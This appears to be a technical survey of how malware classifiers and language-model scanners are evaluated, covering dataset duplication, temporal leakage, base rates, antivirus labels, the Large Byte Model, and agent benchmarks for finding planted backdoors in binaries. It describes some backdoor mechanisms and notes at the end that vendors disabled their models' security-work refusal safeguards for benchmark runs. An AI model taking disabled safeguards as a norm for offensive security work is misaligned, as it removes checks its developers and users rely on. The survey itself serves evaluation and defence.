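| Task and measure | With copies | Without copies |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, accuracy | 97.6% | 97.0% |
| Family, average recall | 59.2% | 40.7% |
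| Behavior, Jaccard index | 0.678 | 0.322 |

Removing copies barely changed the detection score but cut the behavior score by more than half. One likely reason is that a network needs only a few broad clues to tell malware from benign software, while naming the exact family or behavior is much easier if it has memorized the program. Removing copies also changes the mix of malware in the test, so memorization may not explain the whole drop.

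Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, studied classifiers that treat a file's bytes as the pixels of a grayscale image, mostly to identify malware families. When they removed near-identical images from seven benchmarks and retrained the classifiers, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 percentage points on five and did not change significantly on the other two. Adding more copies to the training set did not raise accuracy, which rules out the smaller training set as the cause of the drop.

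Developers usually look for copies by comparing file hashes, which misses any copy that is not identical byte for byte. In MaleX, a collection of more than a million Windows programs, every file had a different hash, but 13.3% of the images made from these files had an exact duplicate. About 17,000 images belonged to groups of identical images that included both malware and benign programs, so no classifier could label all of them correctly from the image alone.

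### Training on the future

Splitting files at random into training and test sets creates a similar problem. Malware families change over time and new ones appear, so a scanner in use always has to classify malware newer than its training data. With a random split, the classifier may train on later versions of a family and then be tested on earlier ones.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much randomly splitting apps into training and test sets inflates the scores of two well-known Android malware classifiers, Drebin and MaMaDroid. Both use features designed by experts, but the flaw is in the test and affects byte classifiers in the same way. The dataset contained 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1 and is high only when both are high. With a random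 split, Drebin scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, they scored 0.58 and 0.32.

A subtler mistake is to collect malware from one period and benign software from another. A classifier can then learn to tell old programs from new ones, for instance by whether they use a recently introduced system function. It can also learn to tell where files came from. Earlier research had shown that classifiers trained on public collections like the one in the MalConv test learned to recognize software "from Microsoft" instead of benign software, so Raff and colleagues used that collection only for testing. Kurlandski and colleagues split their files by date, but took most of their malware from Sorel and most of their benign files from Assemblage and a Windows machine. Some of the 97% accuracy could therefore come from recognizing the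 files' source.

In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the Android experiment with 259,230 apps spanning five years. Drebin's F1 score was 0.85 with a random split and averaged 0.50 over the four years after its training data ended. A neural network using the same features scored 0.84 and 0.49, respectively.

Windows malware seems to change more slowly. Kan and colleagues trained a classifier on three months of feature data from the EMBER collections for 2017 and 2018, and its F1 score averaged 0.80 over the next 21 months. The score dropped after January 2018, but the people who built EMBER had deliberately chosen harder malware for that year, so the drop is not all due to the classifier's age.

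### Half-malicious test sets

MalConv, MalConvGCT and Kurlandski and colleagues' networks were all tested on sets in which about half or more of the files were malicious. Such a high base rate inflates precision and any score that includes it. In an extreme case, Pendlebury and colleagues trained MaMaDroid on a set that was 90% malware and tested it on later apps. Its F1 was 0.96 when 90% of the test apps were malicious and 0.30 when 10% were. Together, the two scores imply that it flagged about half of all benign apps, which barely lowers F1 when only 10% of the test apps are benign.

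The same caution applies to MalConvGCT's 97% accuracy. If it missed 3% of malware and flagged 3% of benign files, only about a quarter of its alarms would be correct when 1% of scanned files are malware.

Kurlandski and colleagues chose an even split between malicious and benign programs because they knew of no study of how common malware is among Windows programs. The rate also depends on what is sampled. Pendlebury and colleagues cite estimates of 6% to 18.8% for Android apps, but also research on software download events in which most of the web addresses were malicious.

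### Labels from antivirus engines

Experts cannot analyze millions of files by hand, so researchers usually take their labels from VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with about 70 antivirus products. The products often disagree. Most studies set a minimum number of detections for calling a file malicious, according to *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025), which requires four. Kan and colleagues also required four for Android apps, but the malware in their Windows data had at least 40.

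Requiring many antivirus engines to flag a file before it is labeled malware avoids labeling harmless files as malicious, but it leaves out malware that few engines recognize. *MH-1M* (2025), which describes a collection of 1.34 million Android apps, reports that requiring more engines makes the labels more reliable but significantly reduces recall. In *LAMDA* (2025), another Android collection, the number of malware samples falls significantly as the minimum rises from four engines to 13. A classifier tested only on files that dozens of engines flag has an easier task than a scanner that must detect new malware.

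Tests often exclude files that only a few antivirus engines flag. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as benign if no engine flagged it and as malicious if at least four did. They excluded the apps in between, which made up about 13% of their source archive. This makes the labels more reliable, but it removes many of the files that a scanner would be most likely to misclassify.

A file that no antivirus engine flags can still be malicious. *AndroTruth* (2025) takes its malware from experts' technical reports, so it can be used to check the engines. At least 42 engines detected every sample of the Cookiethief family, but some samples of the Gigabud family had no detections. *MALET & Katalina* (2026) describes macOS files with no detections that researchers later linked to malicious behavior. If a test set labels such a file benign, a classifier that correctly flags it is counted as raising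 a false alarm.

### EMBER2024 and malware that every engine missed

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) addresses several of these problems with a new dataset of 3.2 million files in six formats, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDF documents. People first submitted these files to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. Files from the first 52 weeks form the training set, and those from the last 12 form the test set. Half the files in each set are malicious. A file counts as malicious if at least five engines without known business ties to one another flag it, and as benign if no engine flags it in a scan at least 30 days after its first submission. The researchers also removed near-duplicates, but they compared only files from the same week, so a near-duplicate of a test file could still be in the training set.

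An additional "challenge set" contains 6,315 malicious files that no engine flagged at first but that later reached the required five detections. Collecting that many meant drawing on the whole period, so some of the files are as old as the training data.

Joyce and colleagues tested a classifier made of decision trees, which used features designed by experts instead of raw bytes. On the ordinary test set it caught 94.5% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%, though they note that many uses need a false positive rate below 0.1%. They also report the PR AUC, which averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of files that are malicious.

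| Malware in the test | Malicious files | Share of test files | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 50% | 0.997 |
| Families absent from training | 2,709 | 0.9% | 0.899 |
| Initially undetected files | 6,315 | 2% | 0.572 |

The lower share of malware explains only part of the drop in the last row. Malware was even rarer in the test with new families, and the score there was much higher. The ROC AUC, which does not depend on the share of malware, also fell, from 0.997 to 0.954. This means the classifier ranked a malicious file below a benign one about 15 times as often as on the ordinary test set.

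On the challenge set, classifiers trained on a single format had a PR AUC of 0.85 for programs built with Microsoft's .NET framework, 0.66 for other 32-bit Windows programs, 0.47 for 64-bit ones and 0.24 for Android apps.

These scores do not show how MalConvGCT would perform on the same files. The dataset contains features and labels but not the files, so anyone testing a byte classifier has to download them from VirusTotal. The challenge set includes only malware that the engines eventually detected. If a malicious file still had no detections at its last scan, it could be in the dataset with a benign label.

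## Laboratory tests of language models that read bytes

A byte classifier gives a file only a score. An analyst who has to act on that score usually wants to know more, such as the malware's family. A language model can answer such questions in words, but an ordinary one has no tokens for bytes. The security company CrowdStrike built one with byte tokens, the Large Byte Model, and Störtz and colleagues report how it performed.

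The Large Byte Model has two kinds of predecessor. The first is general byte-level models such as bGPT, which predict the next byte of any file. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) describes how bGPT's developers tried it on tasks like simulating a processor and converting music files. The second is CrowdStrike's Binary Transformer, a malware classifier that reads bytes without a learned vocabulary. CrowdStrike's *Byte Back* presents this classifier as a step toward a Large Byte Model.

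### Learning tokens from bytes

Byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary by counting. It starts with the 256 possible byte values as tokens, finds the two neighboring tokens that occur together most often, and merges them into a new token. Then it counts again. Suppose the training data were only twelve bytes long:

```
55 89 E5 5D C3 55 89 E5 31 C0 89 E5            12 tokens
55 [89 E5] 5D C3 55 [89 E5] 31 C0 [89 E5]       9 tokens
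[55 89 E5] 5D C3 [55 89 E5] 31 C0 [89 E5]       7 tokens
```

The pair 89 E5 occurs three times, more than any other, so it becomes a token. In the second line, the most frequent pair is 55 followed by the new token, so those two merge too.

A programmer would recognize the result because many functions on 32-bit Intel processors begin with 55 89 E5. The algorithm found this sequence without any knowledge of processors, and the token doesn't encode what the bytes do. Bommarito notes that the token for a similar sequence records that the bytes often occur together, not that they copy the stack pointer.

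Störtz and colleagues ran this procedure on 10 gigabytes of binaries to build a vocabulary of 5,120 tokens. Their tokenizer uses 0.51 to 0.57 tokens per byte, so a token covers slightly less than two bytes on average. A larger vocabulary would save more space. Bommarito's tokenizers averaged 2.1 bytes per token on Windows programs with a vocabulary of 4,096, and 3.3 with one of 65,536. The larger vocabulary encodes the first seven bytes of a Linux program as one token instead of five.

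Tokenization shortens the input only by exploiting repetition, which compressed and encrypted data lack. On an Android package, which is a compressed archive, the smaller vocabulary averaged only 1.07 bytes per token. Packed malware would therefore use up a model's input limit almost as fast as untokenized bytes would.

### Joining the byte tokens to a language model

Inside a language model, an embedder turns each token into a list of numbers, much as the first layer of MalConv does for bytes. Störtz and colleagues took two existing models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and added an embedder for byte tokens alongside each model's existing text embedder. A prompt can therefore contain both a question in English and part of a program, and the byte 55 is represented separately from the number 55 in a sentence. Both base models were old by June 2026. Limited GPU time and the license terms of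 newer models slowed the company's switch.

The models first trained to predict the next byte token in binaries, with ordinary text mixed in to preserve their language ability. They then went through instruction tuning on questions about files, paired with the correct answers.

The real-world data consisted of 631,759 files, cut into chunks of at most 256 kilobytes. About 43% of the files were malicious, 33% benign and 24% adware, which is software that displays unwanted advertising. Windows programs made up 82% of the collection, Linux programs 15% and macOS programs 3%.

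A label such as "malicious" doesn't describe what any particular instruction does. To provide that information, the researchers compiled 44 open-source projects, including the encryption library OpenSSL and the compression tool gzip, which yielded about 5.9 million chunks of machine code. Because they had compiled the code themselves, they could match it with its source. They gave a language model the source and the disassembly and asked it to summarize the general behavior without using names the programmer had chosen. This produced synthetic training data that linked machine code to plain descriptions.

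### What the compiled projects added

Störtz and colleagues compared each model before training on bytes, after training on real files only, and after training on real and synthetic data:

| Task | Llama: before | Real files | Real and synthetic | Mistral: before | Real files | Real and synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File type | 3% | 96% | 96% | 6% | 89% | 98% |
| Malicious, benign or adware (F1) | 8% | 71% | 89% | 22% | 81% | 82% |
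| Malware family | 0% | 60% | 69% | 0% | 39% | 62% |
| Odd instruction out of four | 30% | 27% | 28% | 30% | 36% | 41% |

The study's abstract reports scores ranging from 69% for identifying malware families, with Llama, to 98% for identifying the processor a file was built for, with Mistral.

Synthetic data raised Llama's F1 on the label by 18 percentage points and Mistral's by only one. On malware families, Llama gained 9 points and Mistral 23. Descriptions of harmless programs helped the models name malware, which is a little surprising. The most likely explanation is that a model that has learned what code does needs fewer labeled examples to recognize malicious code. But the models given synthetic data also had more training data overall, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

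The file-type score is less impressive than it looks, because a simple utility can read a program's format and processor from its header. The task is hard only for a chunk from the middle of a file, where the model has to infer the answer from the code.

In the last task in the table, Llama had to pick the one choice in four whose opcode, the part of an instruction that specifies the operation, did not belong with the others. It scored 28%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. Yet the same model became very good at separating valid machine code from invalid sequences, as measured by how well it predicted each. It had learned what machine code looks like far better than what the individual operations do. That may be enough to recognize a known malware family, but it is a weak basis for explaining a new program to an analyst.

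### How far the test resembles real downloads

When files are cut into chunks, parts of the same file can end up in both the training set and the test set. This probably didn't happen, because the numbers of training and test files add up exactly to the total, and a file with chunks in both sets would have been counted twice.

Copies of the same program are a bigger worry. Störtz and colleagues do not describe removing near-duplicates or splitting the data by date. The Linux malware XorDDoS alone accounts for 53,595 files, and it seems unlikely that they all differ substantially. In Kurlandski and colleagues' data, removing copies lowered MalConvGCT's performance far more at naming malware families than at detecting malware. If the same is true of Störtz and colleagues' data, their 69% on naming families is their least reliable figure.

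Two families, XorDDoS and the adware Linkury, make up a third of the files with a family label, and the 20 largest families make up 68%. The models did better on families with more training examples. They needed at least a few hundred examples to identify a family reliably, which limits their use on new families.

The mix may also make the malicious label easier to predict. XorDDoS and Mirai both attack Linux machines, and their combined file count is about two thirds of the number of Linux programs in the collection. A model that could only recognize Linux programs would often be right if it labeled them malicious.

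The researchers left out packed files, although CrowdStrike's own analysts, in a survey for the project, named packed or damaged files, obfuscation and evasion techniques as the main obstacles in their work. They also left out real-world 64-bit programs, so 99% of the real-world files were 32-bit and the rest 16-bit. The only 64-bit code came from the open-source projects. Most current computers run 64-bit software, and the EMBER2024 classifiers did worse on 64-bit Windows programs than on 32-bit ones when tested on malware that antivirus engines had initially missed.

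An F1 of 89% also doesn't show how many false alarms the model would raise. In a simpler test with two labels and equal numbers of malicious and benign files, a scanner that catches 81% of the malware and flags 1% of the benign files would have an F1 of about 89%, and so would one that catches 95% and flags 18%. If 1% of scanned files were malicious, 45% of the first scanner's alarms would be correct, but only 5% of the second's. The third label makes the score even harder to interpret, because confusing adware with malware is a much smaller mistake than blocking a word processor.

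Splitting files into chunks could increase false alarms. A one-megabyte installer fills four chunks, so a scanner built on this model would need a rule for combining four verdicts. If the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of harmless chunks and blocked any installer with a flagged chunk, it would block nearly 4% of harmless installers of this size, assuming the errors were independent. Requiring several flagged chunks would reduce false alarms but could miss malware whose harmful code fits into one chunk.

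The study compared the eight-billion-parameter model only with other language models, so it cannot show whether that model labels malware any better than MalConvGCT, which has roughly 3,000 times fewer parameters. The larger model clearly adds the ability to answer questions, and CrowdStrike has released it to a limited number of analysts for that purpose.

### General-purpose models given bytes

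Störtz and colleagues gave three general-purpose models 400 of the test files, half malware and half benign. They also fine-tuned an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B by training 115 million added parameters, without giving it any byte tokens.

| Model | File type | Label (F1) | Malware family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large Byte Model (Llama) | 96% | 89% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74% | 77% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 69% | 48% |
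| Nemotron 3 Super | 81% | 63% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, lightly fine-tuned | 39% | 37% | 3% |

Random guessing would score about 50% on the label when half the files are malicious, so the general models did better than chance but still poorly. The comparison with the Large Byte Model is uneven because its scores come from the whole test set, including adware, but the researchers also marked the general models' answers leniently, accepting "Win32" for "32-bit Windows PE", for example. The family scores come from only about 200 files, which leaves a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way, but the Large Byte Model's 19-point lead is too large to be explained by sampling error.

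The lightly fine-tuned Llama classified fewer than 43% of the files correctly, the share it would have got right by always answering "malicious". Störtz and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning cannot make up for tokens that do not fit the data. They may well be right, but Llama also had far fewer trainable parameters than the Large Byte Model, so the experiment doesn't show that the tokens caused the poor result.

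Sample answers suggest that readable names in the files helped the general models do as well as they did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attributed one file to Agent Tesla, a program that steals passwords, and listed behaviors such as recording keystrokes and taking webcam pictures. It cited function names from the file as evidence, including kbHook_KeyDown and Sendwebcam_Tick. The file was a .NET program, a type that often keeps such names as readable text. Claude may also have interpreted some of the machine code, but the names alone were enough to identify the program, and an attacker can easily change them.

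Before any training on bytes, Mistral-7B attributed the same file to a different family, Emotet. It gave the same answer for a file that Claude had identified as Linux malware, even though it described Emotet as a Windows trojan. Part of its evidence was a byte sequence containing 55 89 E5, the common function opening from the example above.

### Newer models and raw machine code

Newer models have overtaken these baselines. The closest recent test, by Chacón Sartori, measured how well models edit programs, which also requires reading machine code. Each of six models received a program of about 1.5 kilobytes, written as zeros and ones, and a short request, such as making the program print the larger of two numbers instead of the smaller. The model had one attempt, without tools, to reply with changes to the bits. Hidden tests then ran the edited program.

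Claude Opus 5.5 solved 491 of 500 runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 238, and the other four models solved between 5% and 18%. Nemotron 3 Super, which had the best file-type score among the general models in the CrowdStrike comparison, came last, but its provider's output limit cut off 90% of its attempts.

The weaker models could mostly edit text and tables but not instructions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved 63 of 75 runs that required a change to data, and 26 of 425 that called for a change to instructions. In 20 of those 26, it solved the task without changing the instructions. For example, a model asked to reverse a test could instead swap the two messages that the program printed. This fits the impression from the malware answers that a model can do quite well by relying on a program's readable parts.

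Adding a disassembly to the bits raised DeepSeek's result from 48% to 98%. It made little difference to Claude Opus 5.5, which could already decode the instructions. Claude failed 11 times in total, with and without the disassembly, and in ten of those failures its edited code differed from the compiled solution by a single bit. The usual mistake was a comparison that treated unsigned numbers as signed. Claude did about as well in a separate test with hexadecimal digits, solving 194 of 200 runs compared with 191 in bits.

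In June 2026 the Large Byte Model's abstract stated that language models cannot process raw bytes and answer questions about them. By November the best model could do so, at least for tiny programs. Detecting malware is harder in several ways. The programs in Chacón Sartori's test contained no library code, and each of their ARM instructions was four bytes long, while Intel instructions vary in length. The request also specified what to look for. A scanner has to find potentially harmful behavior without knowing in advance what it will be, and then judge whether it has an innocent purpose.

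Byte tokens still have the advantage of shorter inputs. The hexadecimal prompts, including the instructions to the model, averaged 3,952 tokens, or about 2.6 for each byte of the program. At that rate, a 100-kilobyte program would take about 260,000 tokens, compared with about 55,000 using the Large Byte Model's tokenizer.

### Fine-tuned language models against decision trees

A language model does not need to read bytes if another tool first turns the program into text. Balan, Simion and Gavriluţ (2025) tested this approach at the antivirus company Bitdefender in *Fine Tuning LLMs vs Non-Generative Machine Learning Models*. They ran 136,383 files in an emulator, software that imitates a computer, and recorded which Windows functions each program called and in what order. This is dynamic analysis, so the results are weak evidence of how well language models read bytes. But unlike the CrowdStrike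 comparison, the study compares language models with conventional classifiers and reports false positive rates.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B on lists of function names. The models rated how likely each program was to be malware, from 0 to 9. The 18 conventional configurations, which included decision trees and small neural networks, instead received 600 yes-or-no features, such as whether a program had called two particular functions. The test set had 20,000 malicious and 20,000 benign files.

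Mistral-7B was the most accurate of the three language models. Here it appears at two cutoffs, with the precision that each result would imply if 1% of files were malicious:

| Method | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, flagging scores of 1 or more | 99.2% | 17.1% | 5.5% |
| Mistral-7B, flagging scores of 7 or more | 41.2% | 0.6% | 41% |
| Decision tree | 96.8% | 2.9% | 25% |
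| Conventional models, flagging only if all agree | 79.4% | 1.0% | 44% |

The decision tree missed slightly more malware than Mistral did at the lower cutoff, but raised a sixth as many false alarms. Balan and colleagues conclude that none of the language models reached a practical balance between missed malware and false alarms.

Recall at the higher cutoff is low partly because of how the training files were scored. Each file's score was the number of antivirus engines on VirusTotal that flagged it, divided by 7.5 and rounded down. A score of 7 therefore required at least 53 engines, and only 44% of the malicious training files had that many. A model that reproduced the scores perfectly would have caught about 44% of similar malware at this cutoff, so Mistral's 41% is close to the maximum. Training on a simple malicious-or-benign label might have worked better at low false positive rates.

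The low cutoff explains few of Mistral's false alarms. Raising it from 1 to 5 reduced the false positive rate only from 17.1% to 16.7%, so nearly all the benign files Mistral misclassified were confident mistakes, with scores of 5 or more. The language models may also have had too little training. The settings imply that each was trained on about 22,500 examples, less than a quarter of the 96,383 available.

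Mistral's 91% accuracy on function names is far higher than light fine-tuning achieved on bytes in the CrowdStrike study. Balan and colleagues used the same technique, LoRA. The tasks and data differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap is what one would expect if unsuitable tokens were a large part of the problem.

The language models were also slow, taking between 4 and 13 seconds per file on a machine with four GPUs, while the conventional models took tens of milliseconds. At five seconds per file, that machine would need about 42 hours to scan 30,000 files, which is the number of packages npm receives in a day. Balan and colleagues allow a scanner at most a few hundred milliseconds when a user is waiting to open a file, so these models are too slow for that use. They consider the models more promising as an additional check behind a sandbox, where a verdict already takes seconds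 or minutes and other methods can filter out the benign files.

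## Laboratory tests of language models given decompiled code or analysis tools

Language models learned to program mostly from source code, so decompiled code should suit them better than bytes. Developers have built two kinds of scanner on this idea. In a decompile-then-classify pipeline, a decompiler processes the whole program, its output goes into a prompt, and the model answers once. In an agent design, the model runs the analysis tools itself and chooses what to examine next until it has enough evidence for a verdict. Microsoft's Project Ire, a prototype software classifier, works this way.

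A pipeline shows the model everything the decompiler recovers, but the output can be very long. *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models* (Chawla and Prasad, 2026) mentions a 187-kilobyte program that became about 2.5 megabytes of text. At the common estimate of four characters per token, that is more than 600,000 tokens, probably more than the same bytes would take as hexadecimal digits. An agent can handle much larger programs because it reads only the functions it selects, but it may never open the harmful one.

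### One prompt, one verdict

Chawla and Prasad decompiled Windows programs with Ghidra and gave four language models the code and other results of static analysis. They asked the models for suspicious functions and patterns, then for a one-word answer, "True" for malware or "False". The first test used programs collected in 2017, and all the malware samples were backdoors, which give an attacker hidden access to a computer. The researchers had to leave out many programs whose code was too long, and the remaining set differed from model to model.

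They then tested the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on files from 2025, both as it was and after fine-tuning. The rates below follow from their counts:

| Model | Test files | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2017 | 85% | 79% | 48% |
| Codestral | 2017 | 72% | 62% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2017 | 74% | 47% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2017 | 74% | 14% | 80% |
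| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 59% | 14% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, fine-tuned | 2025 | 84% | 21% | 83% |

Llama flagged most of the harmless programs and was slightly less accurate than a coin toss. Gemini was much better, but if 1% of scanned files like those from 2017 were malicious, only about 5% of its alarms would be correct. A conventional classifier made of decision trees and trained on features from the same collection was 98.5% accurate. All four language models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

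Gemini's accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on the newer files. It missed more malware, but its false positive rate stayed the same. The files' age may not be the only cause. The 2025 malware came from 49 families, including many password stealers, while the 2017 malware was all of one type. The proportion of malware also affects accuracy, because 120 of the 148 newer files were malicious and Gemini had always done worse on malware than on harmless files.

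Chawla and Prasad fine-tuned the model on the 100 smallest malicious and 100 smallest benign files from 2017. It then caught 101 of the 120 newer malicious files, up from 71, which is a large gain from so few examples. But its accuracy of 83% is barely above the 81% that a scanner would get by flagging every file in this test. The test had only 28 benign files, all drivers and system tools that the researchers chose because they do some of the same low-level things as malware. The tuned model flagged six of them and the untuned model flagged four. These numbers are too small to show whether tuning improved the model's judgment or just made it answer "True" more often. Chawla and Prasad also conclude that the tuned model gets worse on newer malware, but they give its score only for the 2025 files.

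Their claim that the tuned model beat the decision trees on the newer files is also doubtful. One table lists the decision trees' accuracy as 74.3%. In another, they catch 106 malicious files and wrongly flag 4 of the 28 benign ones. If those counts are right, the cheaper decision trees were 87.8% accurate and beat the tuned model. Swapping the 4 false alarms with the 24 correctly cleared files gives 74.3%, so one of the tables probably has those two numbers reversed.

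### Java archives and the value of a summary

*MalCVE* (Cristea, Molnes and Li, 2025) applied a longer pipeline to JAR files, which are archives of compiled Java code. Java suits decompilation because its decompilers produce real Java source, while Ghidra produces a C-like approximation from machine code. MalCVE runs one decompiler, then another if the first fails, and skips the file if both fail.

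Malware often hides a function's name by scattering extra letters through it and removing them at run time. MalCVE uses a small program to remove these letters in advance and write the plain name back into the code. The language model then receives the result and returns a structured report with a verdict, a summary of the program, a list of its activities, and traces such as web addresses and created files.

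The models correctly flagged 97% of 3,839 archives from a malware collection, missing 115. Accuracy ranged from 88% to 100% between models. Because every archive was malicious, the 97% measures only recall, and a scanner that called everything malicious would have scored 100%. Cristea and colleagues mention that models sometimes struggled with large benign archives, but they report no false positive rate.

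The malware was also old and well documented. The study focused on archives that exploit three Java flaws from 2012 and 2013. Cristea and colleagues think it unlikely that the models had trained on the files themselves, which require a login to download. But the public description of one of the flaws names the Java functions involved and two of the files that attackers used, so a model could have learned to recognize these attacks without seeing the archives.

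Cristea and colleagues credit the summaries for the accurate verdicts, but they did not test the models without summaries. In the sample report, the verdict comes before the summary. Language models write from beginning to end, so a summary written after the verdict can't have influenced it, although some models may have worked through the code before they began to write.

The summaries are more clearly useful afterward. An analyst who gets a summary instead of only "True" can check specific claims, such as that a program downloads and runs a file. Summaries are also much shorter than code, so MalCVE can pass them to a stronger and more expensive model, which writes search terms for finding the security flaw that the malware exploits. This step was less reliable, and the best model named the right flaw in 44% of cases.

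Summarizing can also make a long program fit into a model's input. Cristea and colleagues describe an earlier study by Walton and others, in which GPT-4o mini summarized Android apps function by function, then class by class, then package by package. Using these summaries, it classified 77% of 200 files correctly. Each round of summarizing may drop a detail that matters, such as where a command comes from.

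MalCVE cost about $0.03 per file, including the search for flaws. At that price, scanning a day's new npm packages would cost about $900.

### Agents looking for planted backdoors

Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, tested agents on BinaryAudit, a benchmark that the software company Quesma built with the reverse engineer Michał Kowalczyk. They added backdoors to four open-source servers: the web server lighttpd, the SSH server Dropbear, the load balancer Sozu, and dnsmasq, which assigns network addresses. They then compiled the programs and gave agents the binaries without the source code. In most tasks, the agent had to report the address of the function that contained the backdoor, so it could not succeed just by guessing that a backdoor was present.

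In one successful test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a backdoor that the researchers had added to lighttpd. The backdoor ran any command sent in an undocumented part of a web request. Claude first searched the files' readable text for words like "shell" and "backdoor" and found nothing suspicious. It then listed the outside functions that each library imports and noticed popen, which runs shell commands. Programs also use popen for legitimate reasons, so Claude used Radare2 to find the function that called it, li_check_debug_header. Claude decompiled that function, saw that it ran text taken from the request, and checked that the main program used it. The search took less than five minutes. It would have been harder if the function's revealing name had not survived compilation.

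Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* ranks 26 models, none newer than GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro share first place in the current ranking, each finding 49% of the backdoors. GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% at its highest effort setting.

Detection depended heavily on the kind of backdoor. According to Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gemini-3.1-pro-preview*, Gemini found six of the dnsmasq backdoors in every run but never found any of the three in Dropbear, whose task names suggest a tampered login check. A backdoor that runs commands usually has to call a function that an agent can search for, whereas a login check that accepts an extra password looks like any other login check.

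Grabowski and colleagues did not heavily obfuscate the backdoors, and they say a skilled person could spot them fairly easily. Some tasks do hide a clue. In Quesma's *dnsmasq Obfuscated Backdoor Detection*, the program builds the text "/bin/sh", the name of the Linux command shell, one character at a time. The rest of the server is ordinary compiled code, unlike a packed program. The researchers left out programs written in Go because the free tools couldn't handle them properly. One of them, Ghidra, took 40 minutes to load a 50-megabyte Go web server and still returned incorrect data.

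### A miss and a false alarm

One of the dnsmasq backdoors was only seven lines long. Computers joining a network send dnsmasq a request that can contain numbered options. If a request contained option 224, which the researchers had invented, the altered program ran the option's contents as a shell command. Anyone on the network could therefore take over the server.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 found the text "/bin/sh" in a backdoored copy of dnsmasq, traced it to the right function and saw the call that started the shell. It judged this to be probably normal, because the real dnsmasq can run a script when it assigns an address. It moved on to other functions without checking where the command came from, and never returned.

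Claude found this backdoor in two thirds of its runs, at an average cost of $2.88. Quesma reports that two much cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7, found it every time for less than ten cents per run. Each model had too few runs to show that the cheaper ones are better scanners, but the results suggest that reading the code was not the difficult part.

Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite mistake. It reported that one server would run a command passed to it through max-cache-ttl, a setting that takes a number of seconds, because the program stored the setting as text, added a few characters and passed the result to popen. The source code checks that the setting is a number and never runs it. Gemini's report gives the hexadecimal number 138 both as the setting's index and as the memory location of the text that gets executed, so it may have connected two unrelated pieces of code because they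 happened to use the same number.

### False alarms, costs and times

BinaryAudit includes eight tasks with clean programs, two for each server. On average, the models in the original test reported a nonexistent problem in 28% of their runs on clean programs. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical scanner needs a false positive rate below 0.001%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a false positive rate of 17%. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of 25%, calculated from the task results in Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.6*. If 1% of scanned programs contained a backdoor, about 3% of Gemini's alarms and 2% of Claude's would be correct. GPT-5.2 Codex raised no false alarms, which makes it the most promising of the three. However, the benchmark's usual three runs per task would give only 24 runs on clean programs. A model with a 10% chance of a false alarm on each run would have about an 8% chance of raising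 none in 24 independent runs.

Running the same agent several times and taking a vote does not necessarily correct a false alarm. In two of Quesma's tests with a clean copy of Sozu, *sozu-backdoor-detect-negative* and *sozu-backdoor-detect-negative2*, 97% and 82% of runs were correct, respectively. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were right in every run of one test and wrong in every run of the other.

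Most files that a scanner receives are clean, so the time and money needed to clear a clean program matter more than those needed to find a backdoor. On the eight clean tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 56 minutes and $5.69 per run, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 16 minutes and $1.00. If each of npm's 30,000 daily packages contained one such program, scanning them all with Gemini would cost $30,000 a day and require about 340 copies running around the clock. Gemini's cost per run is over 30 times MalCVE's cost per file, although the servers in these tasks are much larger than most Java archives. An agent is affordable for the small share of files that a faster scanner has already flagged, or for software that a company is about to install on thousands of machines.

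### Newer models on SRE-Bench

The best agents have improved a great deal since BinaryAudit's results. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) introduced SRE-Bench, which tests reverse engineering, or working out how a program functions without its source code. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs averaging about 16,900 lines of code. The researchers compiled them in different ways and added protection against analysis to about half, which produced 262 test files. An agent solves a file only if it completes all six of the file's tasks.

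The agent's task depends on the program. For a compression tool, the agent has to write a decoder that restores archives exactly. For a game, it must trigger six hidden behaviors that never occur in normal play. Other tasks involve communicating with a server that uses an unknown protocol or taking control of a simulated chip. The malware programs imitate six kinds of harm, including ransomware and secret cryptocurrency mining, and the agent has to write a tool that undoes the damage without altering the user's own data.

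OpenAI reports in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model solved 88.0% of the files in one attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Spence and colleagues report 82.1% and 98.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. These runs had no budget limit, and the companies had turned off the safeguards that make their models refuse risky security work. GPT-6 Astra solved 88% of the malware files in one attempt, compared with 20% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

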